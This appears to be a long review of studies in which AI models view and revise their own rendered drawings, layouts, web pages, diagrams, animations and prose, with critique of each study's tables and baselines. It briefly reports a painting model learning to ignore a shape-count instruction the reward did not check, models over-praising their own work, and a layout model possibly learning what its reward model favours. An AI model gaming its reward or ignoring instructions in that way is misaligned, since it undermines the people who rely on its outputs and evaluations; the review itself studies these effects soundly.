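Training makes the tokens in these sequences more likely under the model. It does so by reducing a quantity called the loss:

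loss = −(1/*K*) × the sum of log *p*(token | everything before it)

The sum covers only the *K* tokens that make up the drawing code and the end signal. It leaves out the prompt and the canvases because the user and the graphics program supply them, not the model. They still affect what the model learns, because it predicts each token from everything before it, including the prompt and canvases. If the canvas helps predict where the next shape goes, the model can lower its loss by using it.

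Including the end signal teaches the model to stop when the canvas shows a finished picture and to keep drawing when something is missing.

This training teaches a model to place the next shape well, which could prevent errors, but it has little to do with repairing them. Every canvas in the examples comes from a finished, published drawing, so the model never practises on a canvas that contains its own mistakes. It can also only add shapes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can cover an early error but not remove it, and they suggest adding commands to delete and replace shapes.

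### Rejecting empty and repeated steps

The trained model sometimes got stuck. In one drawing, it kept redrawing the outline of the same leaf and never got to the watering can. Liang and colleagues therefore added a check called Render-and-Verify, which runs while the model is drawing. Before the program accepts a new fragment, it renders the canvas with the fragment included and applies two tests:

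- **Change:** the average difference in pixel values from the previous canvas must be at least 0.001.
- **Repetition:** the code must not be more than 98% similar to the previous fragment.

If a fragment fails either test, the program discards it and has the model try again with slightly more randomness. After too many failures in a row, the program ends the drawing. The failures could mean that the picture is finished or that the model is stuck, and the check can't distinguish between the two.

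The first test measures only how much a fragment changes the picture, so it easily passes a wing in the wrong place but may reject a small detail. The canvas is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a fragment must change the equivalent of about 50 pixels from white to black to pass. A black pupil with a radius of 3 pixels covers only about 28, so it would fail. Looser and stricter thresholds gave almost the same scores, though, so either such losses are rare or they have little effect on the scores.

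The training data may teach the model to take empty steps. In one published example, a drawing of two interlocking hearts with a drop of liquid, every coordinate in the third path is (98, 72), so the path draws nothing visible, but the model still learns to produce it. Removing such paths from the data might have reduced the need for the check.

### Showing the canvas to untrained models

Liang and colleagues also tried the loop on GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL without the special training. The models drew one fragment at a time and received the canvas after each one. This did not consistently improve on writing the whole drawing in one shot, and it often made the results worse. The table shows GPT-5's results on illustrations.

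| Task | Measure | One-shot | Canvas after each step | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from text | Match with the prompt (CLIP) | 0.293 | 0.281 | Higher |
| Drawing from text | Aesthetic score | 5.195 | 4.807 | Higher |
| Drawing from text | Human preference score | 0.210 | 0.167 | Higher |
| Copying an image | Similarity of content (DINO) | 0.894 | 0.883 | Higher |
| Copying an image | Structural similarity (SSIM) | 0.876 | 0.852 | Higher |
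| Copying an image | Perceptual difference (LPIPS) | 0.345 | 0.388 | Lower |

All of these measures come from programs. The human preference score, for instance, is a model's prediction of what people would like.

GPT-5 did worse on all six measures, but the canvas may not be the cause. The models in the loop also had to draw in small pieces and could not change earlier ones. Liang and colleagues did not report a test of drawing in pieces without the canvas, which would have separated the two effects.

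Two other projects found that working in several turns did not reliably help. *SketchVLM* (2026) has models draw on top of an image to explain their answers to questions about it. Drawing everything in one turn was at least as accurate as drawing over several turns with the earlier strokes in view, and took about a sixth as many turns. When the researchers removed the text description of the earlier strokes and left only the picture, the drawings got noticeably worse, apparently because the models had been relying on the text to know what they had drawn.

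*CANVAS* (2025) tests models on designing app screens with software tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro got its best scores when it planned all its actions in a single turn, while GPT-4.1 did better over several turns. Working in several turns led the models to take more risks, such as copying a button they had designed badly, which repeated the fault.

Most of these results come from models released in 2025. In the tests described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra both did somewhat better when they could see the canvas, so newer general-purpose models may need less special training to benefit from it.

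### Fine-tuning with and without the canvas

Liang and colleagues tested what the canvas added by comparing their model with a version of Qwen3-VL that they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way, without canvases. The table includes FID, which measures how closely a whole set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Lower scores are better for both FID and LPIPS.

| Pictures | Training | FID | CLIP | LPIPS |
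|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | Fine-tuning alone | 148.72 | 0.262 | 0.312 |
| Icons | With the canvas | 127.98 | 0.294 | 0.188 |
| Icons | With the canvas and the check | 127.64 | 0.293 | 0.172 |
| Illustrations | Fine-tuning alone | 155.84 | 0.221 | 0.318 |
| Illustrations | With the canvas | 137.86 | 0.235 | 0.193 |
| Illustrations | With the canvas and the check | 137.79 | 0.237 | 0.178 |

With the canvas, FID fell by 14% on icons and 12% on illustrations, and the perceptual difference between a copy and its original fell by about 40% on both. The check added much less. The version without the canvas drew something like an eye when Liang and colleagues asked for a fried egg, and left out the bars when they asked for a monitor showing a bar chart.

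These gains could overstate the value of seeing the canvas, because the model that saw it also learned from split paths, and no reported version learned from split paths without the canvas. Training a model on the same split paths, with blank images in place of the canvases, would show whether they do. Hiding the canvas from the trained model while it draws would also be a useful test.

The ordinary fine-tuned version may also have been a weak baseline. OmniSVG, which never sees its canvas either, scored an FID of 130.56 on icons, and InternSVG scored 128.80. By comparison, 127.64 is a small improvement. But OmniSVG was trained on 2 million examples and InternSVG on 16 million, both more than Liang and colleagues used. They conclude that looking at the canvas can make up for a large amount of data. That is plausible, but the other two systems also differ from theirs in other ways.

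After training, the small model's illustrations had a higher human preference score than GPT-5's one-shot illustrations, but GPT-5's matched their prompts better (0.293 to 0.237) and had higher aesthetic scores (5.195 to 4.73).

Drawing took 43 seconds per picture with the canvas and 29 seconds without it. Rendering took only 0.04 seconds in total, so almost all of the extra time went on generating more tokens. The remaining failures suggest that the loop helps more with placing shapes than with deciding what to draw. The model drew an ordinary clock when asked for a melting one, and in another picture drew a rainbow but left out the house.

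### Learning from its own bad drafts

In *IntroSVG* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model finishes a whole drawing before looking at it. The same model then acts as critic, using an image of the draft to score it out of 10 and suggest changes. It then writes new code based on the prompt, the old code and its own critique. This repeats until the score reaches 9.5 or the model has made three revisions.

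Wang and colleagues built their training examples from a model's early drafts. They trained the model briefly on finished SVGs, then had it draw SVGs for 50,000 prompts. Many of these drafts had distorted shapes and wrong colours. GPT-4o compared each draft with the original SVG for that prompt and wrote a critique. In one kind of training example, the model sees the prompt and the draft and has to write GPT-4o's critique. In the other, it receives the prompt, the draft's code and the critique, and has to produce the original SVG.

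A flaw in this method is that GPT-4o was given the original drawing, but the model trained to imitate its critiques is not. In the supplement to *IntroSVG*, one sample critique of a picture of a cloud beneath a blue square suggests adding small coloured squares at the top, because the original had them. The prompt does not mention these squares, so a critic given only the prompt and the draft cannot tell that they belong there, and training on such examples could teach a model to invent faults.

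The revisions the model learns from are also more like new drawings than repairs. In a sample about a brown wallet, the corrected version shares none of the draft's shapes or colours. Training on pairs like this teaches the model to start again with some advice, much as the models in the Model Theory project did when they had to delete their first attempt.

In a second stage of training, GPT-4o scored five drawings for each of 10,000 prompts, and Wang and colleagues trained the model to prefer the better ones. This stage covered only first drafts. The table shows the effect of each stage and each round of revision.

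| Version | FID | CLIP | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.10 | 0.2365 | 4.32 |
| After fine-tuning | 30.15 | 0.2472 | 4.81 |
| After preference training | 29.76 | 0.2480 | 4.84 |
| One revision | 28.69 | 0.2511 | 4.86 |
| Two revisions | 27.65 | 0.2509 | 4.88 |
| Three revisions | 26.18 | 0.2529 | 4.89 |

The loop accounts for only about 8% of the total improvement in FID, and training accounts for the rest. Still, each revision lowered FID, the third more than either of the first two, so the limit of three may be too low. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing the picture. Because the loop makes up to four drawings, a fairer baseline would be four independent drafts, with the critic choosing the best.

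Wang and colleagues also ran the loop on general-purpose models without special training and, unlike Liang and colleagues, found improvements. Over three revisions, FID fell from 41.39 to 32.85 for Grok-4, from 35.87 to 32.68 for GPT-5 and from 37.80 to 36.34 for GPT-4o.

Grok-4's gain is smaller than it looks, because its one-shot drawings scored 33.07 elsewhere in the same paper. Measured from each model's own one-shot score, three revisions added only 0.22 for Grok-4, compared with 1.39 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 improved in this loop but got worse when it drew one fragment at a time, probably because here it could plan a whole drawing at once and later change any part of it.

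### Rewarding only the final layout

In *Seeing is Improving*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called VFLM for the narrower task of arranging a given text on a background image, as on a poster. VFLM writes an SVG layout, looks at the rendering, and then either rewrites the code or reports that the layout is satisfactory. A rewrite can move or resize anything in the earlier version.

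In one example, VFLM first made the words "Merry Christmas" so large that they overlapped the silhouette of a castle. After seeing the image, it identified the overlap and the poor contrast. It halved the letter size, moved the words up, changed their color from pink to cream, and then approved the result.

VFLM learned in two stages. In the first, it imitated about 8,000 sample sessions written by another model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, with up to three revisions each. As in the IntroSVG data, the model writing the comments was shown the correct layout.

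The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each task, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The score was based only on the final version in each attempt. It combined text accuracy with a rating from a separate reward model, which Guo and colleagues had trained to tell good layouts from damaged ones.

The table compares VFLM with versions trained in other ways. To measure text accuracy, a program reads the words off the finished image and compares them with the requested text. A perfect score is 1.

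| Version | Text accuracy | Reward model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, first draft | 0.791 | 0.257 |
| Imitation only, final version | 0.798 | 0.261 |
| Imitation of the sessions, then reinforcement learning with one draft | 0.879 | 0.406 |
| One-shot model, with reinforcement learning | 0.924 | 0.496 |
| One-shot model, trained on 40,000 examples | 0.855 | 0.533 |
| VFLM, first draft | 0.907 | 0.542 |
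| VFLM, final version | 0.938 | 0.602 |

Imitation alone taught the model to revise its drafts, but the revisions barely improved them. The rating rose by 0.004 between the first draft and the final version, compared with 0.060 after reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that the teacher's comments were based on a correct layout that the model couldn't see. During reinforcement learning, the model had to improve its own drafts using only what it could see in the image.

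Comparing VFLM's first and final versions may exaggerate what looking adds. The reward depends only on the final version, so training gives less weight to the quality of the first draft. On Crello, another set of layouts, VFLM's first drafts scored lower than the work of both one-shot models, while its final versions scored higher. When VFLM's final versions are compared with the best one-shot results, which is fairer, looking added about 0.014 to text accuracy in the main test instead of 0.031. It added 0.069 to the rating, slightly more than in the comparison of first and final versions.

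The rating comes from the reward model that VFLM trained on, so some of the improvement could be due to VFLM learning what that particular model rates highly. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, also gave the final versions higher marks. Its average rose from 8.32 to 8.59 out of 10 in the main test, and from 7.75 to 8.36 on Crello. On two of the three test sets, though, GPT-4o gave Claude 3.7's single attempts higher marks than VFLM's final versions.

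In a separate study, 16 people preferred VFLM to three other systems for text accuracy and overall appearance, without knowing which system made each layout. They did not compare VFLM's first drafts with its final versions, so the study did not measure the loop's effect.

The supplement to *Seeing is Improving* also reports results for untrained models that were shown the rendering. GPT-4o's text accuracy rose from 0.826 to 0.849 and its rating from 0.356 to 0.366. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that VFLM started from, improved its text accuracy from 0.620 to 0.683, but its rating fell from 0.117 to 0.091. It seems to have fixed some missing or unreadable words but made the design worse.

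### Learning when to stop

Rewarding only the final version discourages the kind of over-revision seen in the models that kept working on the Mona Lisa after their scores had peaked. If VFLM spoils a good layout in its last round, it gets the spoiled layout's lower score, so training favors stopping while the layout is good.

Guo and colleagues also tried a more complicated reward that credited the model for its first draft, each improvement on its best earlier draft, and stopping at a good point. This worked about as well as the simple reward for the first 250 training steps, but then stopped helping and eventually made the model worse. The final versions reached a rating of 0.524, compared with 0.602 under the simple reward. Rewarding improvement can backfire because a weak first draft leaves more room to improve.

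The number of revisions fell over the first 100 training steps, when VFLM often made formatting errors and its revisions tended to make things worse. It rose once the formatting was reliable. The trained model used about 2.5 rounds for short texts and nearly 4 for texts of more than 400 tokens. The extra rounds make sense because long texts offer more chances for words to overlap. But four rounds was also the maximum, so the limit may have cut some of the longer sessions short.

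Render-in-the-Loop learned when to stop from examples, ending its drawings where the original files ended. This works well as long as the canvas resembles one of those files. If the model has put a wheel in the wrong place, no original file shows whether it should stop or keep adding shapes. Reinforcement learning gave VFLM practice with such cases, because it could try both stopping and continuing on its own flawed drafts.

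IntroSVG stops revising a drawing when its own critic gives it a high enough score. The loop therefore ends too early if the critic misses a fault, and runs to its limit if the critic keeps reporting faults that aren't there.

### Painting with eyes closed

Pictures can also help train a model that never sees its own work. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model copy images as SVG code. A program rendered each attempt and rewarded the model based on how the result compared with the original. The model could see the original image but not its own copy. After this training, it did better than a model trained only to imitate examples.

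This kind of training improves the first draft, but it doesn't let the model detect a mistake in the drawing it is working on. A reward also contains much less information than a picture. If two copies both score 0.7, one may have the wrong colours and the other a missing leg. Liang and colleagues make this argument for showing the model its canvas. They also point out that the two approaches are compatible. VFLM, for example, learns from rewards and also sees its drafts.

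Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (September 2026) describes an attempt to use rewards alone to reproduce the work of Surya Narreddi, whose video of watercolours by a language model had more than 1.5 million views. The model writes a short JavaScript program, and a paint simulator turns it into a picture of a hibiscus, with colours that bleed into the paper. The author writes that the model "paints with its eyes closed". Two other models judge the picture, and their judgement is reduced to a single number for training the painter.

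In the original version, 60% of the reward came from a vision-language model that compared the painting with four reference paintings. Another 30% came from a model that predicts what people like. The remaining 10% depended on whether the program worked and how long it was. The average reward in this version rose from 0.45 in the first third of training to 0.72 in the last third.

Most of the early progress came from producing fewer failures, such as nearly blank canvases. The number of paintings with a reward below 0.3 fell from 99 in the first third of training to 16 in the last. The good paintings improved too, and the model began to use more paint. It also learned to ignore an instruction to use 15 to 30 shapes and settled on 7 to 9, since the reward did not depend on the number of shapes. But the paintings within each run became more alike, which the author thinks happened because the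 reference paintings all showed the same kind of flower.

The reference paintings did come from a feedback loop, in which four larger open-weight models each painted from a photograph of a hibiscus and a vision model commented on their pictures over three rounds. The author then rated the results and kept 178. The author writes that the later rounds were better, and takes this as evidence that a loop would help the small model too. But the author gives no figures for the improvement, and this is the opinion of one person who knew how the paintings were made. Unlike the small model, the larger models also had a photograph to work from.

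The first thing the author would try next is letting the model see its painting in progress, but this would make training much slower. Rendering one watercolour took 69 to 96 seconds, because the simulator has to work out how the paint spreads, and rendering took up 70% to 80% of the training time. The full run lasted about 34 hours, and rendering each painting three times instead of once would extend it to more than 80 hours if nothing else changed.

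## Web pages, diagrams and animations revised by a critic

Training a model to look at its own drawings takes many examples and a lot of computing time. Developers can avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and adding a critic that looks at the rendered result. Web pages suit this arrangement well because a browser renders the code almost at once, and cramped text or clashing colours are much easier to spot in a picture than in code.

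### Three rounds of criticism

Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, tested such a loop at Amazon. They took 600 real requests from WebDev Arena, a website where people ask for a web page and vote for the better of two models' answers. After the first draft, each cycle has four steps:

1. A browser takes a screenshot of the page.
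2. A visual critic, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the screenshot with the request and lists problems. It does not see the code.
3. A code critic reads the request, the code and the list, and turns the problems into suggested changes to the code.
4. An improver rewrites the whole page.

The same model writes the first draft, acts as the code critic and rewrites the draft. The study tried Distill-Qwen-14B (a small, open model), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in these roles. When Sonnet 4.5 filled them, it was criticising its own pages.

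A vision-language model then gave every version four scores, each out of 10. Two were for the screenshot (whether it met the request and how good it looked) and two were for the code (whether it met the request and how well written it was). The table shows the average of the four scores.

| Generator | First draft | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Best version of each page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
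| Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.24 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.69 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.44 | 7.71 | 7.82 | 7.86 | 8.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.58 | 7.96 | 8.02 | 8.05 | 8.40 |

The paper's headline gain of 17.8% is the difference between the small model's first drafts and the best version of each page. The average page had gained 6.2% after one cycle, 7.8% after two and 8.7% after three. The first cycle therefore produced about 70% of the three-cycle gain while using a third of the tokens.

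The small model's pages met the request better on screen (up 16.8% after three cycles), but their code got slightly worse (down 3.2%). Sonnet's pages scored 10.7% higher for meeting the request when the judge read the code, but only 2.2% higher when it looked at the screenshot. Sonnet's first drafts already scored above 8 on the screenshot, so they had less room to improve there.

### Keeping the best of four versions

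The system keeps whichever version the judge scored highest. This raises the average score even when the versions are equally good, because some scores will be higher by chance. If a page's four scores varied randomly around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, picking the highest would account for the small model's 6.17.

Some of that variation must be real, since revisions improve some pages and make others worse. But the same judge chose the best pages and reported their scores, so the figures don't show how much of the variation is real and how much is chance in the scoring. A second judge could help separate the two by scoring the chosen pages independently.

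Sansford and colleagues also report that for 86% of Sonnet's pages, the best version came after at least one revision. This is weaker evidence for revision than it seems, because if all four versions were equally good, one of the three revisions would be picked as the best 75% of the time. The program also counted ties in favour of the later version.

The study did not compare the loop with best-of-N, which means making several independent drafts and keeping the one the judge scores highest. For the small model, three cycles used about as many tokens as 18 first drafts. The best of 18 drafts might have scored as well as the best of the loop's four versions.

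### Did the judge share the critic's taste?

The visual critic's instructions include checking how well the page follows the request, along with its layout, colour, typography, spacing and overall appeal. The judge's instructions for the screenshot list mostly the same criteria. A page that follows the critic's advice is therefore likely to score well with the judge, whether or not the person who asked for it would like it. Sansford and colleagues name the model used as the critic but not the one used as the judge, so the two could be the same.

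On 200 pairs of pages for which a human voter had a clear preference, the judge agreed with the voter on 69.5%, disagreed on 22.0% and gave equal scores to the rest. A version of the judge that gave one overall mark agreed on only 48.5%. But these pairs came from WebDev Arena's contests between models, and nobody asked people to compare a page before and after revision. If the critic and the judge share a bias, such as one towards extra sections, changes that reflect it could be counted as improvements.

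Two results suggest that the judge did not raise scores just because a page had been revised. The small model's scores for code fell, and it gained only 1.5% when it revised its page without a critic. The second result does not show how much the screenshot contributed, because the small model also lost the advice of a much stronger model. Sonnet gained 4.9% after one cycle as its own critic, so a stronger critic is not essential. Having Sonnet criticise its pages from the code alone would have shown what the screenshot added.

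### Learning to do without the critic

Sansford and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model on the best versions of pages for 1,200 other requests, to see whether it could write pages like these in one pass. Its score rose by 4.4%, a quarter of the headline gain and half of the average gain after three cycles. It used about 2,600 tokens per page, compared with 46,000 for the three cycles.

The model seems to have learned general habits better than how to handle particular requests. Its score for appearance rose by 5.7%, over half of what the three cycles achieved. Its score for meeting the request on screen rose by only 2.9%, compared with 16.8% for the cycles. Advice about spacing or contrast applies to almost any page, but someone has to look at the particular page to notice that a search box is missing.

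### Why the maker should not be the judge

Anthropic described a similar loop in an engineering report in March 2026. In its system, a generator makes the page or program and an evaluator criticises it. Most of the report's assessments are the opinion of the engineer who designed the system.

The engineer separated the two roles because models tended to praise their own work confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, which has no equivalent of a software test. This tendency resembles models' blind spot for errors in their own text.

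Even though the evaluator was separate from the generator, it was too lenient at first because it was still a language model judging a language model's work. In early runs, it found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. According to the report, making a separate evaluator sceptical in this way was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

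The Amazon critic saw one still screenshot, and the generator had instructions to make everything visible in it. Anthropic's evaluator controlled a live browser, so it could move around the page, take its own screenshots and, when testing whole applications, click the buttons. It found faults that a screenshot cannot show. In a music program, for example, users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button did not capture sound.

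The evaluator still could not judge the music, because Claude cannot hear. The engineer thought this made the feedback less useful for musical taste.

In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built a tool for making retro video games, first alone and then with the full system. The game did not respond to the controls in the first version but was playable in the second, which cost over 20 times as much. Each setup was run only once, and the full system also had a planner that turned the one-sentence request into a list of 16 features, so the evaluator is only one possible reason for the better result.

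The evaluator's value also depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.6, the engineer found it unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably, but still useful for harder parts of a build. The models of late 2026 are stronger still, so a critic that was worth its cost in March may now be a waste of money on the same task.

### When the critic passes bad work

A critic can end the loop too early by accepting work that still has a fault. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in scientific papers. They used 100 requests to change an existing drawing, such as removing the teeth from a shark. The code is hard to interpret, so a model asked to remove the teeth may remove the fins instead.

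A generator edited the code, and a verifier scored the result and explained what was wrong. The loop ended at a perfect score or after five attempts. Eight people then rated the edits from 1 to 5, independently of the verifier. The table counts only a 5 as a good edit, so some of the "flawed" edits were nearly right.

| Verifier | Generator | What the verifier saw | Flawed edits among those it passed | Good edits it rejected |
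|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Code and images | 29% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Images only | 24% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-30B | Code and images | 31% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | Code and images | 72% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | Images only | 68% | 22% |

These figures use the pass mark that worked best for each verifier. When Qwen checked its own work, nearly three quarters of the edits it passed were flawed.

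Gemini's 29% looks better partly because most of its edits were good before verification. Suppose 60 of 100 edits are good, as in one of the study's tests. A verifier with Gemini's error rates would pass 57 of the 60 good ones but also about 23 of the 40 flawed ones, which is more than half. Gemini's best result on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines both kinds of error, was 0.815. Approving all 100 edits would have scored 0.75.

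Reux and colleagues also tried more elaborate verifiers. One broke the request into a checklist, while others wrote programs to measure colours, sizes and positions. None did consistently better than a model that was shown the code and the images.

The effect on the drawings depended on how good the generator was. Qwen got only 20 to 24 of the 100 edits right at first, and 33 to 36 with Gemini's feedback. It improved about as much with its own feedback as with a dummy verifier that always said the change was missing and asked for it again. Qwen's comments on its own work therefore did little more than prompt another attempt.

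Gemini started with about 75 good edits. Checking its own images added about two, while the dummy verifier lowered the total because it made Gemini keep changing drawings that were already right. The break-even formula for revision explains the contrast. When 75% of edits start out right, revision helps only if the share of wrong edits it fixes is more than three times the share of right edits it spoils. When 22% start out right, revision helps even if the share it spoils is three times the share it fixes.

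Gemini benefited most from a reliable signal to stop. Its best result, 85 good edits, came with a verifier that suggested no changes and only scored each drawing by its similarity to images people had already rated as perfect. Those images would not be available for a new request, and neither would the correct answers used to decide when GPT-4 should stop checking its arithmetic.

The researchers also read 138 pieces of feedback to see why the loop so often failed to improve the picture. Some comments described things that were not in the picture or misunderstood the request. Others were correct but vague, left out some of the faults, or criticised the drawing in general instead of addressing the requested change. Even good comments often had no effect, because Qwen did not act on them or made invisible changes, such as reformatting the code. The edits that were perfect in the end followed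 comments that named every fault, said where it was and explained how to fix it.

### Four kinds of feedback on an animation

The form of the feedback can also matter when the critic stays the same. In *Animation2Code*, Ji, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) gave models a short web animation and had them write code to reproduce it. They compared four refinement loops, each using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B as generator, critic and editor. All four loops started from the same first attempt and ran for three rounds.

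- **Single critic:** the critic watches the target and the attempt, and lists the differences.
- **Describe first:** the model writes a description of the target's objects, motion and timing at the start, and the critic uses it in every round.
- **Caption bridge:** the model writes a caption for each of the two videos, and the critic compares the captions without seeing the videos.
- **Dual critic:** one critic looks at the rendered animations and another at the code.

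The dual critic did best on both appearance and motion. It divides the work in the same way as the Amazon loop, though its second critic adds a call to each round.

All four loops improved most in the first round and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues plotted the best score each animation had reached so far, so the curves could not have fallen even if later rounds had made the animations worse.

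With the dual critic, similarity of appearance rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and similarity of motion rose from 0.23 to 0.28. The small model's motion score was then close to the 0.29 that GPT-5.4 got in a single attempt. None of the models did well on motion, and the best score, by Gemini 3 Flash, was 0.32. Models often drew the right objects but moved them along the wrong paths. The share of programs that ran successfully stayed at 85.5% after the refinement.

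Fine-tuning did not help here, unlike in the Amazon study. When Ji and colleagues trained the small model on the original code of other animations, more of its programs ran, but the appearance score fell to 0.56 and more of the animations did not move. The Amazon model learned from improved versions of its own pages, which may have been easier to imitate than code by many people.

### When there is a picture to match

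Like the animation models, models that rebuild a web page from a screenshot have a target to compare their work with. A fault in such a task is a difference between two images. The critic should therefore have an easier job, since it does not have to decide what good design is.

In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to draft a page from a screenshot and polish the draft after seeing it rendered. On real web pages, the share of results that a judge considered close to the target rose from 66% for the draft to 74% for the fifth version. On simpler, artificial pages, it rose from 92% to 97% and then stopped improving. Elsewhere in the paper, the fully trained model scores 76.5% on the real-page benchmark with a draft alone. The 66% may therefore come from an earlier version of the model or a different selection of pages, and better training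 can improve results as much as four rounds of polishing.

In each of the first four rounds, about a third of the revisions brought no improvement, which the averages don't show. Revisions helped 74.5% of the time when a page's first draft scored below 80 out of 100, and 53.1% of the time when it scored 80 or above. Part of this gap could be chance, because a page that scored low through bad luck will tend to score higher next time whatever the model does. But the gap also fits the general pattern that revision helps weak work more than strong work.

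A model that drafted well could still revise poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted 62.6% of the real pages well enough, but when Yang and colleagues gave it somebody else's draft of a real page to improve, it succeeded only 17% of the time. Their own 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 80% of the time and GPT-5 85%. The judge in this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also labelled the comparisons used to train the reward for Yang and colleagues' model, so that model was trained towards preferences similar to the judge's. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 94% of such comparisons, so a large distortion is unlikely.

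*LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic's impression of the two images with measurements. The system describes the target screenshot as a set of elements, each with a position, size, text and colour. After each rendering, it describes the current page in the same way and lists the differences, such as a block that starts 87 pixels from the left instead of 51. It also points to the code that probably produced each element.

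The table shows one round of repair by GPT-5.2, given the same drafts but different feedback. The last column is an independent score for similarity to the target. The drafts scored 91.2 before the repair.

| Feedback | Differences repaired | Elements newly broken per page | Similarity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 34.0% | 14.6 | 91.6 |
| Descriptions of the target and the current page | 11.8% | 2.4 | 90.0 |
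| The same, with a list of differences | 46.3% | 4.9 | 91.9 |
| The same, with code locations as well | 53.8% | 5.1 | 93.1 |

With only the two descriptions, GPT-5.2 repaired 11.8% of the differences between the pages. Adding the list of differences raised this to 46.3%, although GPT-5.2 could have worked out everything on the list from the descriptions. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the differences.

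Screenshot feedback broke an average of 14.6 elements per page. This count can overstate the damage, because an element counted as broken if its centre was more than 12 pixels out of place, and one extra line near the top could push everything below it over that limit. The similarity score still rose slightly. The repair figures also favour LiveWorkspace, because they come from the same kind of measurements that it uses as feedback. Its advantage over screenshots on the independent score was smaller, at 1.5 points.

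A full run gives a better estimate of how much it helps a model to see its work. GPT-5.2 scored 91.2 in one shot and 91.8 with up to three rounds of screenshot feedback. LiveWorkspace reached 93.6 with the same number of calls, but an unrevised draft based on its description of the target already scored 92.3. About half of its gain over the one-shot score came from studying the target more carefully before starting. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.2 in a single attempt.

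Xiao and colleagues also ran five rounds of revision on 50 pages. With LiveWorkspace, the score rose from 90.7 to about 92.2 in the first round and stayed there, while scores with screenshot feedback fluctuated. When the system wrote a new description of the target before every round, the final score was 91.2. Each new description could contain different mistakes, so the model was working toward a slightly different target each round.

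### When there is nothing to match

A request for an attractive website has no such target, so the critic has to supply the standard as well as apply it. For its design experiments, Anthropic wrote the standard down as four criteria:

- **Design quality:** the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- **Originality:** the page shows deliberate choices, and not templates or typical AI habits such as purple gradients over white cards.
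- **Craft:** the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of the text are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** people can find what they need and use it without guessing.

The engineer gave the first two criteria more weight because Claude already did well on the others but tended to produce bland pages. The evaluator also received examples with detailed scores, partly to keep its scoring consistent between rounds. In open-ended design, these examples partly serve the purpose that a fixed description of the target serves in copying tasks.

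The generator also received the criteria, and its first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without them, so some of the improvement did not come from looking at the result. The criteria also influenced the style in ways the engineer had not intended. The line "the best designs are museum quality" made the pages look more alike. A team that writes instructions for such a critic is therefore also choosing a style, even if it only means to ask for quality.

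Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. The evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, and the pages became more complicated as the generator tried more ambitious ideas in response to criticism. Later versions tended to be better overall, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The engineer may not prefer the version the evaluator scored highest, so a person needs to be able to look through every version.

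One run shows why stopping early can also be a mistake. The generator was working on a website for a Dutch art museum, and by the ninth round it had made a polished, dark landing page much like the one the engineer expected. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a 3D room with a chequered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways between galleries. The engineer had not seen a leap like that from a single attempt, though the report does not compare the run with ten separate attempts at the same request.

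The generator had instructions to decide after every evaluation whether to refine its design or try a completely different one, which allowed it to start over in the tenth version. If the critic could only have asked for corrections, the loop would probably have produced a tidier version of the same landing page.

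## Revising the same prose again and again

A model that revises an essay can read every word of its draft, so poor visual perception can't explain a bad revision. But there is no correct answer or target picture to compare the essay with. In most experiments on repeated revision, the model has only its own text and an instruction to improve it.

### Ten rounds with no new information

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to improve their own answers over ten rounds. The tasks covered arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. In half of the 144 sequences, the model received only its previous answer and the instruction. In the other half, DeVilling added one outside check at round three, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact.

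DeVilling measured how much the text changed in each round by edit distance, which is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the next. Dividing by length makes long and short texts comparable:

change = edit distance / length of the longer version

A result of 0 means that the two versions are identical. The table shows the sequences without the outside check.

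| Model | Change in rounds 1–2 | Change in rounds 6–7 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 37% |
| All three | 0.193 | 0.087 | 55% |

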